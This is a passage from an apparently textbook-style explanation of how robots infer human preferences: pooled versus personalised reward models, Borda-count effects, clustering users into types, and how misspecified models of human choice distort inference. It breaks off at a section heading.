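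| Latent variable | one reward function with an extra input that describes the person | several from each of many people, then a few from each new user | people unlike anyone in the training data |

All four can use the same Boltzmann formula for a single choice. They differ in whose choices the robot combines.

### How pooling picks a winner

A pooled model treats all the labels as if one person had given them. Suppose 60% of users have Ben's weights and 40% have Ann's. At β = 1, users overall pick the long route in 55% of comparisons. The pooled model fits this result with a single user who prefers the long route by 0.19 units of reward, although every real user prefers one route or the other by a full unit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". A robot that maximises the pooled reward always takes the long route,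 so people like Ann never get the route they prefer.

Pooling users' answers at least follows the majority when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of users rank three motions A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers according to their ranking. The table shows how often each motion wins.

| Motion | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
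|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, so voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to C. Ranking options by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning on pooled data ranks options in the same order as the Borda count.

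This happens because the model has only one number per motion with which to explain all the win rates. Ignoring a small optional penalty on large rewards, the best fit satisfies this condition for every option a:

sum over rivals c of [predicted chance that a beats c] = sum over rivals c of [actual chance that a beats c]

In the example, the best fit gives B a reward 0.3 higher than A's and A a reward 1.2 higher than C's, so it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, which add up to the same total. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted total, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest reward, even if it loses to the runner-up head to head.

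The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any reward. The last assumption often fails in robotics. A robot that learns only a weight for time and a weight for clearance can't raise the score of one motion without changing others, so the Borda count is only a guide to what it will learn.

The assumption about pairs gives the designer a lot of influence. If the robot showed people B against C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. If C weren't an option, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Pooling isn't neutral, because a designer can change the winner by adding a motion that nobody ranks first or by changing how often people see it. The Borda result has at least one exception. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that pooled learning follows the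 majority when a single person labels each comparison.

### Whether the Borda winner is a bad choice

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of this example with five people and three colours, and questions whether the Borda winner reflects what the group wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same tendency as favouring consensus and smoothing over sharp disagreement. For a robot that many people share, B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last.

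Comparisons between two options can't always show which has the higher average reward, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people value A at 10 and B at 9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average is then 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the majority instead values B at only 1 and the minority values A at 8, the averages are 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B. The majority prefers A and the minority prefers B in both cases, so people can give identical answers even though the option with the higher average has changed. Siththaranjan's team proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from this kind of data.

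Pooling does recover that ranking if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. But it can fail badly when one option matters enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

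The same could happen with a delivery robot that announces itself aloud. If the announcement annoys 90% of pedestrians, lowering their reward by 1 unit each, but raises reward by 20 units for each of the 10% who can't see the robot coming, the average gain is 1.1 units. Yet pedestrians would choose silence in 90% of comparisons. However, Siththaranjan's team points out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

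People can also gain by misreporting what they want. In the example with three motions, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the robot would choose A.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average reward a method can lose in the worst case, with each person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If every user gives one comparison and β is 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. Pooled learning guarantees even less, and its guarantee can worsen exponentially as β grows if the robot's new behaviour must also stay close to some earlier behaviour, a common requirement when training language models. Typical losses may be much smaller.

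### What anonymous labels leave out

A designer who wants to do better than pooling needs to know who gave which label. If half of all users are like Ann and half are like Ben, together they pick the long route 50% of the time, just as a population in which nobody cares would. But if the robot asks each person the same question twice, that person's two answers agree 61% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one.

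*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of learning methods can't reliably estimate from anonymous labels how much people differ. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough for a partial correction. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous comparisons reveal which way people lean overall, but that collecting more comparisons won't reveal certain finer facts about the disagreement.

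*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a system can recover the average preference from anonymous choices if it also records how long each choice took. Its model assumes that people decide faster when they feel strongly. It also assumes that everyone is equally cautious before answering, which may not hold.

Siththaranjan's team proposes learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot data in which some labels were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when given only the helpfulness labels, 77% when given only the harmlessness labels, and 53% when given both. A designer can take a drop like this as a warning that the labels conflict, but it doesn't show what the person in front of the robot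 wants.

### Sorting people into types

Individual models avoid the problem of combining preferences, but each one learns only from its own user. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) sought a compromise in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, having noticed that people working in teams tend to follow only a few broad strategies, even when their detailed preferences vary a lot.

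In one study, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot to show how they wanted it to drill, giving three demonstrations each. The software described each type of person with a table of how likely each action was to follow the last one. It assigned every demonstration to the type whose table made it most likely, recalculated the tables, and repeated these two steps until the assignments stopped changing. To choose the number of types, it tried every number from two to ten, with a penalty for each extra table.

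The method sorted people into two types. "Safe" people wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" people wanted it to drill each screw straight away. These assignments matched an expert's 96.5% of the time. The robot then used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one reward function per type, and tracked how likely its current partner was to be each type.

In a simulation, people placed screws in a different order from the one they had demonstrated. A robot that had learned only from its own partner did worse as these changes became more frequent, because it had no experience of the new situations. The robot that used types was unaffected, since other people of the same type had already demonstrated what to do.

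In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea with real partners. An industrial robot held a box while a person refinished one of its sides. The robot learned four types from 15 people, then worked with 36 others, 30 of whom were included in the analysis. Each participant also tried a robot that used reward functions written by an expert and one that they directed by voice.

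Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they directed it (p < 0.01). They also found the robot more responsive with the learned types than with the expert's version (p = 0.01). Average times were 103 seconds with the learned types, 111 with the expert's version and 107 with voice commands, but these differences weren't significant. Participants were significantly faster with the learned types than with voice commands from two of the four working positions, where they struggled to work out how to move the box, and slower from one where the right commands were obvious. Some participants preferred to be in control.

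This experiment is better evidence that a robot can recognise a type quickly than that people naturally fall into types. The researchers told participants where to stand, and participants' preferred box position depended on where they stood. Their "type" therefore depended largely on the situation, and the same participant belonged to different types in different trials.

### Describing each person by a point

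*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each person by a list of numbers, z, instead of assigning them one type from a short list. The system has to infer z, which is called a latent variable because nobody can observe it directly. Two people with similar tastes get nearby values of z, and someone can fall between two common tastes.

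One neural network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same person and produces a probability distribution over z. Another gives each state s a reward r(s, z), so the same state can score differently for different people. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the person's labels given z − distance between the person's distribution over z and a shared starting distribution

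The second term stops the encoder from giving every user an arbitrary value of z that fits their few labels perfectly. For a new user, the robot collects a few labels, infers z and uses a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that takes z as an input, so it doesn't have to train a new model.

Comparisons reveal little about the scale of rewards, so the learned rewards could be large for one person and tiny for another. This made it hard to train a single policy for everyone. Poddar's team fixed this by replacing each state's reward with the average chance that a given person would prefer that state to others. This is again a Borda count, but it is calculated separately for each person, so no one else's preferences affect it.

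The team tested the method on simulated robots. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different goals, the pooled model averaged the goals and went to the wrong one for every user. Variational preference learning did about as well as a system that knew each user's goal. Choosing questions by information gain halved the number the method needed to reach the same performance.

In tests on text, one kind of user preferred helpful answers and the other preferred honest ones. Variational preference learning predicted 75% of their choices, against 50% for the pooled model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of a new user's labels were wrong, but did no better when half were, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. All these users were artificial, because there wasn't yet enough realistic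 data from people with diverse preferences.

The method can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes "posterior collapse", in which z no longer distinguishes one kind of user from another. The penalty in the training formula is smallest when every user gets the same distribution over z, so training can drift towards this if z does little to improve prediction. The model is then in effect a pooled model, although its designers may believe it adapts to everyone.

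### PREC: learning the types and their rewards together

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, return to the idea of sorting people into types with a method called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). Users watch short clips of a robot moving and label each one good or bad. The manufacturer decides in advance how many groups, K, it can support.

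PREC first trains a shared encoder on everyone's clips, ignoring the labels. The encoder learns to turn each state and action into 128 numbers by predicting how the robot's state will change next. This lets it learn how the robot moves from all the clips, unaffected by mistaken labels. PREC then freezes the encoder.

Next, each group k gets its own small network that turns the encoder's output into rewards. If R_k is the average reward over a clip, then

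P(good | group k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R_k))

Multiplying the probabilities of all of a user's labels gives L_k, which measures how well group k explains that user. PREC alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. It calculates the probability that the user belongs to each group, which is proportional to the group's prior probability times L_k, and assigns the user to the most probable one.
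2. It retrains each group's reward network on its members' labels at full weight, and on everyone else's at a weight of 0.05.

Fifty labels are plenty for the first step. If each of a user's labels has a probability of 0.7 under one group and 0.6 under another, the odds favor the first group by about 2,200 to 1 after 50 labels, but only about 2 to 1 after five.

The weight of 0.05, called the "leak", prevents a small group's network from fitting too closely to a handful of labels. It also pulls the most unusual users furthest towards everyone else. With 30 users who give 50 labels each, a group of ten has 500 labels, and the leak adds the equivalent of 50 from outsiders. A group of two has 100 and gets the equivalent of 70 from outsiders. Someone alone in a group would have 50 and get the equivalent of 72.5, so the outsiders' labels would outweigh their own.

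Kim's team proves that neither step can lower a measure of fit, so the measure converges. Convergence doesn't guarantee that PREC finds the best grouping. Once the groups are settled, PREC trains one policy per group from recorded data, so no user has to interact with a robot that is still learning by trial and error.

The clustering test used 30 scripted users with 50 labels each, on four simulated walking or running robots. Each user scored a clip by a weighted sum of three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, and called it good if the score was above 0.5. The silhouette score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much closer users' true weights are to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group.

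| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

PREC's lead is small with two groups of users and large with five. The strongest alternatives estimated each user's preferences separately before grouping users, and errors in those estimates matter more when the groups have similar preferences. These alternatives did worse even though, unlike PREC, they had access to the three features that the scripted users' scores were based on.

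### Average, worst-off and Nash welfare

Well-separated groups are useful only if the resulting policies suit people. Kim's team scored each policy with its users' own formulas and combined the scores in three ways. Average welfare is the mean over all users, worst-off welfare is the mean of the lowest 30%, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which drops sharply if anyone does very badly. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than three scores of 0.6 (0.63 against 0.60) but a lower Nash welfare (0.43 against 0.60).

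The 30 scripted users gave 50 labels each for two of the simulated robots and 100 for the other two. With three or five groups, PREC scored highest on all three measures for every robot when the labels had no errors. It kept most of this advantage when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The table averages PREC's results over two, three and five groups, and the last column shows the results without the leak.

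| Simulated robot | Average | Worst-off | Nash | Worst-off, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.565 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 | 0.146 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.553 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 | 0.364 |

The leak improved welfare for the worst-off users with all four robots, so in these tests the extra stability helped those users more than having their own reward function. But the results could still be poor. These users called a clip bad if it scored 0.5 or less, and for Ant even the average score was below that.

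The best design also depends on how many labels each person gives. On Hopper, PREC did much better overall than individual models when users gave 10 to 50 labels. Individual models improved steadily with more labels, and at 500 they had the highest average and Nash welfare. If each label took five seconds, 500 would take about 42 minutes. That might be reasonable for someone who will wear an exoskeleton every day, but not for a hotel guest.

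When labels were scarce, pooling was at or near the top for the welfare of the worst-off, possibly because a bland compromise is safer for an unusual person than a policy based on a wrong guess about them. It then fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

PREC also beat variational preference learning, but this comparison is less informative because Kim's team had to rebuild that method for good-or-bad labels, and thirty users are a small sample for learning a whole space of preferences. None of these tests used real people or physical robots. The scripted users' tastes were always a weighted sum of three features, which probably made them easier to group than real people.

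### The case for having only a few policies

Kim's team argues that keeping the number of policies small is worthwhile even when labels are plentiful, because somebody has to check each policy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use. A manufacturer could do this for five policies but hardly for ten thousand. Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024) made a similar argument earlier about healthcare and automated driving in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*. Their algorithms match each user to one of a small set of policies while improving the policies to maximise total welfare.

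The argument is plausible, but it is only about the number of policies. A regulator would presumably also want to check how the software assigns patients to policies, since a gait that is safe for one group may not be safe for a patient assigned to that group by mistake. The argument also doesn't clearly rule out a latent variable. A manufacturer could limit z to a range and test policies throughout it, as it might test an adjustable seat, although this would be harder if small changes in z caused large changes in movement.

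### People who fit no type

PREC assigns every user to a group, even when the best-fitting group explains their labels poorly. In the screw task, someone who wants the drill to stay still until they have stepped back would be grouped as "safe", because they want all the screws in place before drilling starts. But the policy for that group starts drilling as soon as the last screw is in, when the person may still be leaning over the work.

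People with rare preferences may not influence what the types are. If 5% of people share some need, a sample of 15 people, like the one in the 2015 experiment, has a 46% chance of including none of them. With 30 people, the chance is still 21%. Even when the sample includes a few, a manufacturer that can support only three policies may have to merge them with a larger group. People whose disabilities affect how they move are likely to be among those left out, even though they are among the people assistive robots are meant for.

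More groups would help, but each would have fewer members to learn from and would need its own safety checks. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest starting a new user on the policy for their type and then refining it as the robot learns more about them. A person with unusual preferences would then have to give fewer labels. However, each refined policy would again be unique to one person, so the manufacturer would no longer have only a few to check.

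## How a wrong model of the human distorts what is inferred

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given, without testing whether any of them is true. PREC is similar in that it has to put every user in some group.

Suppose a robot assumes that every user has either Ann's weights or Ben's, and a user picks the long route in 60 of 100 comparisons. At β = 1, Ann would pick it about 27 times and Ben about 73 times. Neither fits. Even someone with Ben's weights, the closer match, would have well under a 1% chance of picking it 60 times or fewer. Yet because the user picked the long route 20 more times than the alternative, the robot favours Ben's weights by odds of almost 500 million to 1.

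More data would only make the robot more certain. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) explains that when the truth is not among the candidates, fitting a model to data normally leads to the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another.

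A missing feature can cause this, but so can a wrong assumption about how the person chooses, what options they had, or how much they already know about the task.

### People who don't look far ahead

Suppose a robot is learning whether its user likes a café ten minutes' walk away. A coffee kiosk by the door is worth 1 unit to the user. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the café is worth 3 units or 0, after allowing for the walk. At β = 1, someone who values the café at 3 would choose the kiosk 12% of the time, and someone who values it at 0 would do so 73% of the time. After seeing the user choose the kiosk three times, the robot is 99.6% sure that the user doesn't want the café.

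But if this user never plans more than five minutes ahead, the café didn't affect the decision. The user would have gone to the kiosk either way, so a robot that accounted for this would still estimate 50%.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such mistakes by simulating people with known biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation s to a perfectly rational person:

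V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ V(s′)]

The person picks the action with the highest average sum of the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks that value for each step of delay. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| max | picks worse actions by mistake (Boltzmann) |
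| P | overestimates their own control, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| r | minds losses more than they enjoy gains |
| the sum | cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
| γ | neglects the future |

In 20 small random environments, a simulated robot had to choose among 64 reward functions. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its starting belief. This mistake also harmed its inferences far more than the biases themselves did. When the robot had the correct model of each bias, its accuracy varied much less from one bias to another.

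An approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. The model could still be good enough when the robot confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount. In the café example, a robot that models the user as planning four minutes ahead instead of five still correctly draws no conclusion.

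*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Boltzmann formula but varies β from one response to the next. Setting β near 0 for the kiosk visits would prevent the false conclusion, but it would also discard anything those visits could reveal about the kiosk.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that, in random environments, every bias they tried except loss aversion could make inference more accurate at the right strength, provided the robot modelled the bias correctly and had enough data. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

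The reason is clearest in their simulated merge, where a driver could have any of four reward functions. Far-sighted drivers merged between two other cars whatever speed they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. In the table, the maximum information gained is 1.39, and a similarity of 1 means the inferred weights were in exactly the right proportions.

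| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity to true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Ordinary mistakes can help in the same way. A user who never makes mistakes always picks the long route, whether they prefer it by 1 unit or by 3. At β = 1, a user who prefers it by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by 3 units picks it 95% of the time, so a robot that knows β can tell them apart.

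These results all came from simulations, and a robot needs a more precise model of a person to benefit from their bias than to avoid harm from it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. For this merge, such demonstrations are probably best done in a simulator.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. If a robot assumes that the shopper compared the two, it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

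This kind of mistake can make a robot infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose Ben is guiding a robot arm with a joystick and can manage only the short route and another that takes just as long but brushes his sleeve. He picks the short route because he prefers it to the other. The robot's list of the routes Ben could have chosen leaves out the sleeve-brushing route and wrongly includes the long route and the wide one. Of the three routes on that list, Ben likes the short one least and Ann likes it best, so the robot assigns an 88% probability to Ben having Ann's weights. With the correct list, it would have slightly favoured Ben's own weights, at 57%.

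Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across small grids with lava. Regret in the table is the reward a robot loses by having the wrong list of options instead of the right one, so negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| The robot's list | Did the person have the best option on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| omits some of the person's options | yes | 0.04 |
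| includes options the person lacked | yes | −0.04 |
| does both | yes | −0.001 |
| includes options the person lacked | no | 0.23 |
| does both | no | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The joystick example belongs in that row, where the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, leading the robot to learn the opposite of the truth.

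The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same thing from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero in this case if each mistake is as likely as its mirror image. A single mistake can still do harm, and real mistakes may not balance out, for example if designers overestimate what people notice more often than they underestimate it.

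In a test of a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. This ruled out a path that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long path through some of it. The robot drew badly wrong conclusions, with a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since omitting options can turn the mild mistakes of the fourth row into the severe ones of the fifth. That would help only a little with the joystick. Adding the sleeve-brushing route to the list lowers the robot's confidence in Ann's weights only from 88% to 84%, because the robot still assumes Ben has two options that he doesn't have.

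### People who are still learning

Suppose an automated car offers a brisk ride and a gentle one. The gentle ride is worth 0 to everyone, while the brisk one is worth +1 to some passengers and −1 to others. A new passenger tries the brisk ride, then picks the gentle one next time. If the car assumes that passengers already know what they like, the two choices cancel out, and its estimated probability that the passenger likes brisk rides stays at 50%. But if the passenger began by rating both rides at 0 and revised the brisk ride's rating after trying it, the first choice was a guess and only the switch is evidence. The switch makes it 73% likely that this passenger dislikes brisk rides.

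Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use a similar example in which one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the fruit is instead random, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who doesn't know it will tend to repeat an action that happened to produce the fruit they like, which reveals their taste.

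In a larger simulation there were 25 possible reward functions, and the robot initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. A robot that assumed the demonstrator was experienced had barely raised that probability after 181 demonstrations by a learner. Mistaking an experienced demonstrator for a learner also harmed inference. But the robot needed only a rough model of how the person learned. In one case it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across most values of a setting that controlled the learning process.

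The earliest demonstrations misled the robot most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But Giles and Chan's learners followed standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and people may learn differently.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a robot can in principle infer about a learner's preferences. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. The robot can then work out which action is best, but in general nothing more. For example, someone who always takes the long route may love it or may like all the routes equally.

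The robot can learn much more if the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β and their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. It simply counts choices and calculates

R(a) = (1/β) × [log(share of choices that were a) − average of the log shares]

If the shares are 73% and 27% and β is 1, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives the correct gap of 1 unit. When the person learns at a typical rate, 100 times as many choices make the robot's error roughly ten times smaller.

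This method does not account for learning. The theorem therefore implies that treating a learner as experienced can be a temporary mistake, which is more encouraging than Giles and Chan's simulations. But the mistake may last too long for a robot that has to be useful in its first week.

### How much harm a small error can do

No model of a human will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

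The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like positions on a dial. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any margin of error, however small, some possible person behaves within that margin of the model but has preference weights far from those the robot infers. The demonstrated actions are that person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible.

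Suppose a user sets a speed dial to its maximum, and the robot infers that they like speed. The user may actually like going slowly and behave just as the robot's model predicts, except for an odd attraction to a narrow range at the very top of the dial. This range can be so narrow that they rarely choose a setting in it, so the model is almost right about them. But the proof relies on choosing this quirk after the data are known and placing it exactly where the user's choice fell, so Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

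The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

It assumes that a single set of weights, θ, best explains the person's behaviour. It also assumes that both the behaviour and the model of it are strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate has made someone stop choosing vanilla, raising it further can't make them go back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

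Suppose θ, the amount by which a user prefers the long route, is truly 1. The robot's model assumes β = 1 and predicts that the user will pick that route 73% of the time, but this user chooses more consistently and picks it 80% of the time. With plenty of data, the robot infers a θ of 1.39, which is 0.39 too high. The KL divergence is 0.013. If θ must lie between −1.5 and 1.5, the theorem guarantees an error of no more than about 0.42. If θ can be anywhere from −5 to 5, the guarantee weakens to 3.7, because near the ends of that range the choice is almost certain and hardly changes with θ, which makes c tiny. The theorem bounds the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error.

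Hong and colleagues tested how error in the human model relates to error in the inferred reward, using simulated grids and Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some misjudged the effects of their actions, and some were still learning. The reward error rose with the model error, but less than proportionally.

The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single imitation of all ten and treated it as the true person. They first gave the robot a model of a near-perfect player, then gradually blended in the imitation. As they did, the robot inferred the landing pad's position more accurately, and small errors in the model never caused huge errors in what it inferred.

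This is encouraging, but the blend was certain to approach the right answer because the researchers already had it. A designer who corrects one bias at a time can't be sure each step brings the model closer to the person. Combining ten players also hides the differences between them.

### The case against the encouraging result

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that usually no single reward function fits best, and that Hong's team did not establish when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between weights. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the weights a lot but doesn't change which behaviour is best. A tiny reward function and its exact negative have similar weights but reward opposite behaviour.

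Skalse and Abate's own measure is 0 if two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. By this measure, a wrong β does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards. But Skalse and Abate assume that the robot knows exactly how the person behaves. When the robot has seen only a few choices, overestimating β is still dangerous.

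A wrong discount factor is much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in γ can lead the robot to infer a reward function about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. Suppose a person with γ = 0.99 doesn't care about visiting a certain room. If the robot assumes γ = 0.98, it can explain this indifference by a reward of 980 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. At the person's real discount factor, the same reward and penalty give each visit a net value of −10, which could outweigh all of the person's real preferences. Small errors about the effects of actions can do similar damage.

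People may not have a fixed discount factor. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that behavioural research favours hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones.

Hong's team, by contrast, found that the error in predicted behaviour is at most proportional to the error in γ. The two results are compatible because Hong's first assumption rules out rival explanations like the 980 and the 1,000, which a robot that learns only weights for time and clearance can't represent either. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the hypothesis space could avoid some of their worst cases, but the limited space must then include the true reward function.

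They also prove that the usual noisy models are sensitive to small errors in observed behaviour. If a user picks the long route 51% of the time and the robot estimates 49%, the robot infers the opposite preference. This may not matter if the user barely cares which route is taken, but a user who cares a lot and chooses erratically can produce the same figures.

### What the 2026 theory adds

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that small errors in the model of the person do little harm if some reward function close to the true one fully explains the person's behaviour. With enough data, the learned reward function then works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour would. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the task, or who is either more or less consistent than the robot assumes. It offers little reassurance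 about the user who never considers the café, because the reward function that explains that user's choices values the café at 0 instead of 3.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with learning from comparisons when part of the situation is hidden and the learner's model of how it changes is slightly wrong. With suitable settings, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the learner's average error about what is hidden, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the bias.

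These guarantees make the outlook better than Skalse and Abate's worst cases suggest. But neither applies when a robot is badly wrong about what the person noticed or how far ahead they planned, and those errors did the most damage in the simulations.

### Learning the human model from data

A robot could try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two studies of this approach. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the human model and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning both at once from the same behaviour always allows useless solutions, even if the robot favours simple explanations.

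The simplest such solution uses a negative β. A user who picks the long route 73% of the time may prefer it by 1 unit and have a β of 1, or dislike it by 1 unit and have a β of −1. Both explanations predict the same choices, so choices alone can't determine either the sign or the size of β.

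## How a robot can detect that its model of the person does not fit

In the example of the user who picks the long route in 60 of 100 comparisons, a robot that fixes β at 1 favours Ben's weights by almost 500 million to one, although they fit badly. A robot that can also consider other values of β will find that β = 0.4 makes these choices over 50 times as probable as β = 1 does, and lowers the odds in favour of Ben's weights to about 3,000 to one. The low β suggests that time and clearance explain little of this user's behaviour.

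A robot can therefore estimate β during the interaction and treat it as confidence in its human model, not as a trait of the person. This works only if the weights have a fixed size, as Ann's and Ben's do, because otherwise the robot can't infer β from choices alone.

### How confidence falls and distance grows

Suppose a robot considers two values, β = 1 and β = 0.1, and starts with equal odds. The person then takes an action that the model values at 2 less than the alternative. This has a probability of 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 0.1, so

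P(β = 1 | action) = (0.12 × 0.5) / (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.21

A second such action lowers the belief to 0.07. Confidence returns more slowly because an action that fits the model is weaker evidence, with a probability of 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.1. The person would have to take six of these in a row to bring the belief back above 0.5.

The robot predicts what happens next by averaging over both values of β. Suppose the person is walking past, and each worse action is a 40-centimetre step towards the robot. The probability that the person takes five of these steps in a row is 0.002% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 0.1. The table shows how far away the robot must stay to keep the risk of contact below 1%.

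| What the person has done | Belief in β = 1 | Distance the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Three expected actions | 80% | 1.6 m |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 2.0 m |
| One surprising action | 21% | 2.4 m |
| Two surprising actions | 7% | 2.4 m |

The second surprise adds no distance, because the robot is already relying mostly on β = 0.1.

### A quadcopter and a coffee spill

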